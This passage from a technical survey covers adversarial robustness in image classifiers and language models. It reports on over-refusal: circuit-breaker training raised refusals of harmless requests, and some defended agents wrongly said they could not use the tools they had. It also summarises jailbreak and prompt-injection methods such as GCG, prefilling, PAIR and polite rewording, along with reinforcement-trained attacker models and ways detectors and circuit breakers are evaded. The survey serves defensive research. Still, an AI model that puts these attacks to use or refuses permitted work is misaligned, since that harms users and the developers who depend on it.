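The current leader has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which faced a weaker attack. The leader comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that takes a finished robust network, here the best one from Bartoldson and colleagues, and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so that small changes to those values have no effect.

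AutoAttack does not account for this extra step, so the score could be too high. *MeanSparse* includes an adaptive attack designed to account for it. On a much smaller network, this attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but part of the gain remained.

No later adversarially trained model appears to have scored higher. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists a defence that scores 76.60% under AutoAttack but 69.55% under an attack that averages over the defence's randomness. This defence uses purification, in which a diffusion model cleans each image before it is classified. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that RobustBench leaves out defences that rely on randomness at test time because adaptive attacks often break them.

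### A ceiling near 90%

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out why even CIFAR-10, a toy dataset by modern standards, remained unsolved. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants. The terms with N and D shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. In the full formula, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. With a perfect image generator, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

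The formula indicated that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million weights scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one. The study's best network reached 73.71%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation in the study's largest run, so the estimate could easily be wrong.

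The researchers also tested whether people could do better than their best network. AutoAttack had fooled the network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team tried to classify the altered versions. They scored about 25 percentage points lower on these than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%. The team used the three people's answers and GPT-4's to judge 727 images invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, at least two of the three people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

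The close match between the two estimates of 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the panel was tiny, its members knew the project, and nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images. The attack also targeted the network, so the result is little evidence of how people would do against an attack aimed at them. Still, some of the invalid pictures plainly show a different animal. A budget of 8/255 is enough to change what a 32-by-32 picture depicts, so a perfect score on this benchmark would require a classifier to give answers that people would call wrong. Without the 727 invalid images, the best network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still fails on about a fifth of the valid images.

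### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a noisy number whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 0.03, each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time.

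Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, but it can turn a weak feature's lean of 0.03 towards the right label into a lean of 0.03 towards the wrong one. The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No cleverer combination escapes the problem. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to treat them the same way, so it will get one of them wrong. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, its robust accuracy can be at most:

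δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Extra data doesn't help, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attributed the difficulty instead to the amount of data that robustness requires. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, they studied two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre in d dimensions. With the right amount of scatter, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of d.

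A classifier learned from one example copies that example's noise into its weights. On clean inputs the effects of the noisy weights mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them all add up, so robust learning needs more examples to average out the noise. For a CIFAR-10 image the square root of d is about 55, but photographs don't form two round clouds, so this figure isn't a forecast for them. In another artificial problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, a simple nonlinear step removed the need for extra data.

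### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but their proof uses an artificial task, and classifying photographs may not be like it. Some researchers think that today's losses in accuracy come mostly from too little data or poor methods.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* gives an example in which some predictor has no clean error and no robust error. Training on altered copies of a small dataset can still raise the clean error, because the dataset has too few examples to determine the predictor and the altered copies move it towards a worse solution. Unlabelled data fixes this. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the usual definition of robust error, which requires the same answer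 everywhere within the budget. The invalid images in the human test show that this requirement is sometimes unreasonable.

Newer methods also improve clean and robust accuracy together. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards a diffusion model's representation of the original. They report gains in both accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. If adding a loss term can raise both, earlier methods had not reached any fundamental limit.

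The leaderboard's history also supports this. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, although larger networks and better pretraining explain part of the increase. Data and methods clearly caused some of the trade-off. But no robust model matches the best ordinary one on any of the four tests, and raising β in TRADES still increases robustness while lowering clean accuracy. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap is permanent.

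### How much of image space a network accepts

Another way to look at the problem is to examine which images a network puts in a class, including ones that no person would. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it by gradient steps until a network gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. They repeated this many times and measured in how many directions the resulting images varied. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

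d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j. d is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 3,072 if it spreads equally over all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image.

The estimated dimension d was about 3,060 for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network's images and about 20 for the photographs. The images that the network accepts as cats therefore extend in almost every direction, and most of them look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because a set that fills nearly all of image space passes close to every photograph of a dog. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the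 set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

If they are right, more robust networks should accept lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues checked 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70% and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension, even though nobody had trained the networks for low dimension. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. A few of the generated images were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer, but only in these networks and only for the classes with the lowest dimension.

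The correlation fits the theory, but there are reasons to expect it even if the theory is wrong. The generated images begin as noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. A small change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network classify it as a cat, so the finished images keep nearly all of that variation. A robust network requires a larger change, so its images keep less. The dimension is then partly another measurement of robustness, not a separate cause of it. The 90% confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, so the threshold selects a more extreme set of images for them. A stronger test would be to train a network specifically for low dimension and see whether it becomes robust.

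### Robust networks and human judgement

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks are beginning to see like people, as the recognisable horses might suggest. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

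The four classifiers behind the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is chance. The majority vote of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The chance result is partly due to the experiment's design. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four has to be about 50%. The experiment also found that none of the four did noticeably better than the others.

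The more telling comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with participants. This is weak evidence against a link, because all 17 rank near the top of the leaderboard and differ too little for a modest correlation to show. Salvatore and colleagues compared networks across a much wider range, but they and Reznik and colleagues both found that the best robust networks remain far from human perception. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only in small neighbourhoods around its training images, and most of their pictures lie well outside these.

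### Robustness to one change and not another

The same limit matters for security because an attacker can exceed the budget the developer chose. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 ImageNet models with a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with larger budgets. A typical model, a DenseNet121, classified 63.5% of clean images correctly, 33.3% under a 20-step PGD attack at 2/255, and 8.1% at 5/255.

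Accuracy falls even further when the attacker's budget limits a different kind of change from the one used in training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) covers attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. A sticker on a sign is closer to this kind of attack than to one that adjusts every pixel by 8/255. When the attack could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, two networks trained against max-norm attacks and two trained against L2 attacks each kept less than 12% accuracy. A network trained against few-pixel attacks kept about a third.

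In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training usually also makes a classifier more reliable under random changes of limited size, often more so than methods designed for that purpose. Training on random changes did not make classifiers comparably robust to attacks.

### Robust models as sources of attacks

A robust model can also help someone attack other models, by serving as the source for a transfer-based attack. Awad and colleagues made adversarial images on small ImageNet models and tested them on larger ones, with and without adversarial training. The numbers are the accuracy of the model under attack, so lower means a more successful attack:

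| Images made on | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attackers gain a modest advantage against ordinary models by making adversarial images on a robust model instead of an ordinary one. The advantage is large against other robust models, which resist images made on ordinary models fairly well but do very badly against images made on each other.

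Awad and colleagues think this happens because robust models rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, such as an animal's head and legs, so an attack on one model also damages what the others use. Their evidence is a handful of visualisations. The explanation fits earlier experiments, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which images made against robust networks also fooled people more easily.

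The test used a budget of 16/255, eight times what the models had trained on, so it doesn't show that attacks transfer between robust models within their intended budget. The result still matters for a developer who plans to publish a robust model's weights while using a similar model in a product, because the published copy gives attackers a better source of adversarial images that transfer to other models than an ordinary model would.

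## Adversarial training for language models

Researchers have had to rework every part of adversarial training for language models because text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change, and there is often no single correct label.

### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. If the list has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to add ten of them to a prompt. The usual automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. Wong and colleagues completed an entire PGD training run on CIFAR-10 in the time GCG takes to find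 three or four prompts.

The aim of the attack is different too. An attacker who wants a classifier to fail only has to push it off the correct label, whereas someone attacking a language model usually wants a particular kind of output. The attack used in training therefore steers the model towards a specific bad answer, and the weight update has to make that answer less likely. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the loss in three parts:

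−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

Here x + δ is the attacked prompt, y is a safe answer and ŷ is the harmful one. The first term makes the model more likely to produce y, and the second makes it less likely to produce ŷ. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ), included because a model could do very well on the first two terms by refusing everything.

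The safe answer depends on the threat. A model should refuse a jailbreak, but refusing is a failure when the threat is a prompt injection, because the user asked for something legitimate and the model still has to read the document that contains the planted instruction. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also does not stop it from following planted instructions that are harmless in themselves, such as "print 10" at the end of a job applicant's CV.

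### Training on prompts found by automated attack

Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, guards against jailbreaks and stays closest to the image recipe:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a harmful answer it is meant to produce.
2. Before each weight update, draw eight prompts and improve them with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
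4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the prompts don't all become alike.

Carrying the prompts over from one batch to the next, an idea borrowed from "free" adversarial training for images, makes this computationally practical. Training still took 16 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

The GCG attack succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against a model trained with R2D2, compared with about 30% for the next most robust models, two versions of Llama 2. R2D2 helped much less against PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent English. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack. Adversarially trained image classifiers also resist mainly the kinds of attack used in their training.

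Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when the request began with "Could you please". Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands, because most of the harmful requests in its training data were phrased that way. Standard knowledge tests missed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn, and the model refused mainly when the template was present.

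### Perturbing the embeddings

Before processing a token, a language model looks up its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. An attack can change these numbers by small amounts, so PGD within a budget is possible again. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings of a harmful prompt, with a budget of 5% to 10% of an embedding's average size, and then updates the weights with the three-part loss. A variant called CAPO replaces the third term with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

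The perturbed embeddings generally match no real tokens, so nobody could type the attacks used in training. The resulting robustness still largely carried over to real prompts. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT-trained model, compared with 40% against a closely related model trained with R2D2. GCG, PAIR and a third attack never succeeded against the best CAPO model, but each of these tests used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the CAT-trained models. As a control, running CAPO without perturbing the embeddings produced no gain in robustness.

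CAT needs 20 passes through the model to make one training attack, while R2D2 needs 2,570. Later work has mostly built on CAT. *MixAT* (2025) adds some real text attacks to the perturbed embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT has a similar running time, and cites evidence that training on short attack suffixes protects against much longer ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why robustness to embedding attacks carries over to attacks on the actual input. For a simplified linear transformer, it derives a bound on the error under input attacks, and the bound gets tighter as training allows larger embedding perturbations.

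### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers a model computes internally instead of its input. Each layer of the model updates a list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use PGD to perturb these numbers at four evenly spaced layers until a harmful answer becomes likely, then train the model to refuse anyway. They perturb the numbers only at the prompt's tokens and limit the size of the perturbation separately at each layer. The hope is that the inner layers represent requests more abstractly than the words do, so that training against one perturbation also protects against many differently worded jailbreaks.

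They tested this on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The figures below are attack success rates, except for the last row:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Refusal training without any perturbation made PAIR more successful, so more refusal examples may not always help. The last column combines two kinds of perturbation, so the table doesn't show how much the latent perturbations contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic grader sometimes counts failed attacks as successes. They could still jailbreak the model by hand.

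In a separate comparison on Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. It used only about 36 times less processor time, so the pass counts in this literature overstate how much computation the faster methods save.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models without using attacks. They argue that there are countless ways to ask for something harmful, but the model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it produces the harmful answer. Their method changes those states so that they no longer lead to a harmful answer.

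Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers, often with the request removed so that the model's existing refusals don't get in the way. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and examples of correct refusals. At step t of T, the loss is:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · max(0, cos(h₀(xₛ), h(xₛ))) + α(t/2T) · ‖h₀(xᵣ) − h(xᵣ)‖₂

- h₀(xₛ) and h(xₛ) are the internal activations that the frozen original model and the model in training produce on a harmful text xₛ.
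- The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Minimising it turns the new activations away from the ones that used to produce the harmful answer. The maximum with 0 stops the training at a right angle, since pushing on to the opposite direction serves no purpose.
- The second term is the distance between old and new activations on a retained text xᵣ. It keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text the same.
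- α sets the overall strength. At the start, all the weight is on the first term, and by the end the two terms have equal weight.

When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its activations turn off course and the text usually becomes incoherent or stops. Zou and colleagues compared the attack success rates on Mistral models with 7 billion weights:

| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
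|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 does better than circuit breakers only on tests that resemble its training and on one test that translates requests into other languages. Circuit breakers protect much more evenly across attacks, which supports the argument for acting on the harmful answer and not on the prompt. Their protection depends on the kinds of harm in the training set, and a model trained only on cybercrime generalised less well to other categories than one trained on broader material. The last attack in the table, which perturbs embeddings, was also too weak. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to that attack,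 though only someone with the weights can carry it out.

The model's benchmark scores fell by less than 1%, and Zou and colleagues describe the loss of ability as almost nil. But refusals of ordinary requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. For a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, the Llama 3 increase means 40,000 more refusals a day.

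Circuit breakers, a jailbreak defence, can stop an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser) from making plainly harmful tool calls. They don't trigger when an injected instruction asks for a usually harmless action, such as forwarding a file.

### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

A database that receives commands and user data in one string can execute data as a command. The lasting fix for these injection attacks was to send the two separately, and *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. A program places the developer's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, marks them with reserved tokens, and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data. The model trains on examples with a stray instruction in the data section, where the target is the answer to the developer's instruction.

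StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written injection to below 2%. GCG still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97% without StruQ.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace this weakness to the training loss. In a ten-class problem, making the right label more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, so raising the probability of the right one barely affects the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains the model on triples of an injected input, the answer to the real instruction and the answer to the injected one. It uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method, to raise the probability of the first answer relative to the second. A script can make the triples without human judgement by pasting one training example's instruction into another's data.

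The most successful optimised attack, such as GCG, worked at these rates:

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

Neither method is adversarial training in the full sense, because the injections are simple and a script writes them all before training starts. That shortcut fails for image classifiers. SecAlign's strong results despite this suggest that the model learned something more general than its training examples. But the test was narrow. The injected instruction always told the model to print one fixed phrase, and the tasks were single questions rather than the long tool-using jobs in which prompt injection does the most damage.

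### The cost to agents

Results are worse on such tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran defended models on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools for email, banking, travel and office work. They occasionally added suspicious-sounding phrases to the tools' output, but no real attacks.

| Model | Valid first action | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
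| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |

The first-action column is the strongest evidence against these defences, because at that point the agent has seen only its instructions and the user's request. SecAlign models often generated replies stating that they could not use the tools they had just been given, and StruQ models mostly generated malformed commands.

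Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. The abstract says defended models timed out on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for undefended models, but the 99% is for Mistral and the 13% is for Llama 3. Undefended Mistral timed out on 49.5%. Completions and timeouts also add up to 100% for every model, so "completed" may only mean that the run ended in time, whether or not the agent did the job. Li and Zhao also report that defence training made models refuse fewer attacks, but many of those attacks were jailbreaks, and neither StruQ nor SecAlign trains a model to refuse anything.

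The damage does seem to be real, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found a cause. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model would return an empty answer. Their first fix places about half of the injections at the start of the data. The second takes the training answers from the model itself instead of an older one, so that training doesn't also change the model's style.

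With both fixes, a Llama model with 70 billion weights solved 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, but it solved only 15.5% if either fix was missing. The undefended model solved 59.8%, so the training must have improved something besides security. Injections succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7%. Using answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, gave worse results than using the model's own. The "tax" looks more like a result of flawed training data than an unavoidable effect of defending agents. Li and Zhao's table also suggests this, since Meta-SecAlign is the only defence in it that largely preserved the agent's ability to do its tasks.

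### Reinforcement learning against an attacker model

Templates are easy to produce but predictable, and searching for each attack separately is slow. Developers can instead train a second language model to write the attacks, rewarding it whenever an injection works. They then use the successful injections as training data for the model being defended. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), companies commonly pair automated attacks with adversarial training in this way.

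An experiment by He and colleagues is good evidence that training against a strong attacker doesn't guarantee a robust model. They compared two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on only 33.39%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also produced the less robust model in two of three further comparisons. Each comparison used 40 test cases, so the large difference is 19 successes against 11, and the other three are differences of one or two cases. These results are not good evidence that training against a stronger attacker makes a model less robust.

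He and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker model finds one trick that works and then rewords it thousands of times. Their method, PIPETTE, keeps a dictionary of the strategies found so far, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished, and gives the attacker extra reward for successes that the dictionary doesn't account for. When attacks were repeatedly refined against the defender trained on the results, between 0% and 10% of them succeeded.

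How a model is trained to resist injections affects how well it still performs its tasks. Undefended, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights solved 40.2% of the AgentDojo tasks. After training to copy recorded correct actions in the presence of injections, it solved about 16%. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded it only for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, it solved 26% to 30%. A single reward for a whole run doesn't identify which step went wrong, so PIPETTE adds feedback on individual tokens. He and colleagues report that this keeps performance close to the undefended level.

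### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion weights, though robustness differed a lot between families. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports the same for seven models of 3 to 14 billion weights, and adds that the ranking of models changes with how one judges an attack's success.

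Model size matters once adversarial training begins. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more to process. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it might eventually reverse, although that extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

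Defenders can also use more computation when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early OpenAI reasoning models reason for longer and found that the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero without adversarial training for those tasks, though there were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. If so, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but can't replace it.

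Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust when the reasoning is hidden, but found that it makes them less robust when attackers can access the intermediate steps. Hiding the steps may not be enough, because some attacks extract them, and a model that calls tools while it reasons is still vulnerable.

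## Detecting attacked inputs, and why this is nearly as hard as classifying them

Instead of retraining the classifier, a developer can add a detector, which either passes on the classifier's answer or rejects the input. After a rejection, the system can ask for another picture or send the case to a person. When attackers don't know about the detector, detection is often easier than classification, because the detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture, not work out what it shows. But most detectors fail almost completely against attackers who know about them. A short proof from 2022 gives a reason not to expect much better, which is that detecting attacked inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them.

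### How detectors work

The most direct method is to train a second classifier. The developer attacks every training image, labels the originals "clean" and the altered copies "attacked", and trains a network to tell them apart. In one variant, the main classifier gets an extra label for attacked images. In another, the second network reads the activations of an inner layer of the main classifier instead of the pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt all three detectors and confirmed that they catch nearly all images made with simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method.

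Other detectors compute a statistic that should differ between clean and attacked inputs. Kernel density estimation checks whether an image looks normal to the network for the label it received:

density(x) = average over s in Xₜ of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

Here h(x) is the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer, t is the label the classifier gave to x, Xₜ is the set of training images with that label, and σ sets how close two lists must be to count as similar. The detector flags an image if its density is too low. Another statistic measures how much the classifier's answers vary over about 30 runs, each with a different random set of neurons switched off, a technique called dropout. The developer flags the image if the answers vary too much.

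Feature squeezing detects attacked inputs by checking how much the classifier's output changes when the input loses some detail. He, Wei and colleagues tested a version in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colour levels should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. For each pair of these three images, the detector adds up the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities. It flags the input if the largest total exceeds a threshold, such as 0.3076.

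Suppose the classifier gives the original image a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", but gives the smoothed copy 30% and 70%. The differences add up to 1.2, so the detector flags the image. If the smoothed copy gets 85% and 15% instead, the differences add up to 0.1 and the image passes.

Several detectors apply similar ideas to models that handle both images and text. *GeoDetect* (2026) measures where an image's internal representation lies relative to those of clean images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for features in a model's activations that attacks tend to change. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) was trained on PGD images and still performs well on four other kinds of attack.

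### Setting the threshold

Every detector produces a score, and the developer has to choose a threshold above which it rejects an input. Developers usually do this by running the detector on clean images held out from training. To allow 1% false alarms with 10,000 clean images, the developer sets the threshold so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it. This step requires no attacked images, which helps because nobody knows what future attacks will look like.

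A 1% false alarm rate sounds low, but attacks are usually rare. Suppose attackers have altered 100 of 1,000,000 inputs. A detector that catches 95% of attacks flags 95 of those 100, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs. That makes about 10,094 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is a real attack. Lower false alarm rates help a lot:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real attacks flagged | Share of flags that are real |
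|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

The table keeps detection at 95%, which is optimistic, because a threshold that flags fewer clean inputs also misses more attacks. Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure, since a rate of 0.01% on 10,000 clean images is a single flagged image. How low the rate needs to be depends on what happens after an input is flagged. If the user only has to take another photograph, 1% may be fine, but few organisations would pay people to review 10,094 images to find 95 attacks.

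Research papers often test detectors under much easier conditions. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* sets its detection threshold for a 2% false alarm rate and uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If a detector caught 95% of the attacked images in such a test, about 98% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 0.5% among the million inputs above.

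Many papers report only the AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at a low false alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate instead.

### How ten detectors failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that there is a detector. The second has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. The third knows how the developer built the detector, but has to train a copy on different data.

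Their attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong label, so a useful detector should force the attacker to make larger changes. The distances in this table are average L2 sizes of the change, before and after adding the detector:

| Detector | Attacker who doesn't know about it | Attacker with white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label for attacked images | Catches 98.5% on digits | Fails every time; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
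| Separate classifier on pixels | Catches 98% on digits | Fails every time; 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate classifier on an inner layer | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Fails; 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Fails |
| Classifier that sees only the main components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | 92% false alarms on digits, 98% on CIFAR-10 | – |
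| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Misses a set of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images | – |
| Kernel density | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Fails on digits; 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Fails 98% of the time; 2.05 to 3.68 on digits |
| Blurring the image first | Undoes 80% of weak attacks on digits | Fails; no increase |

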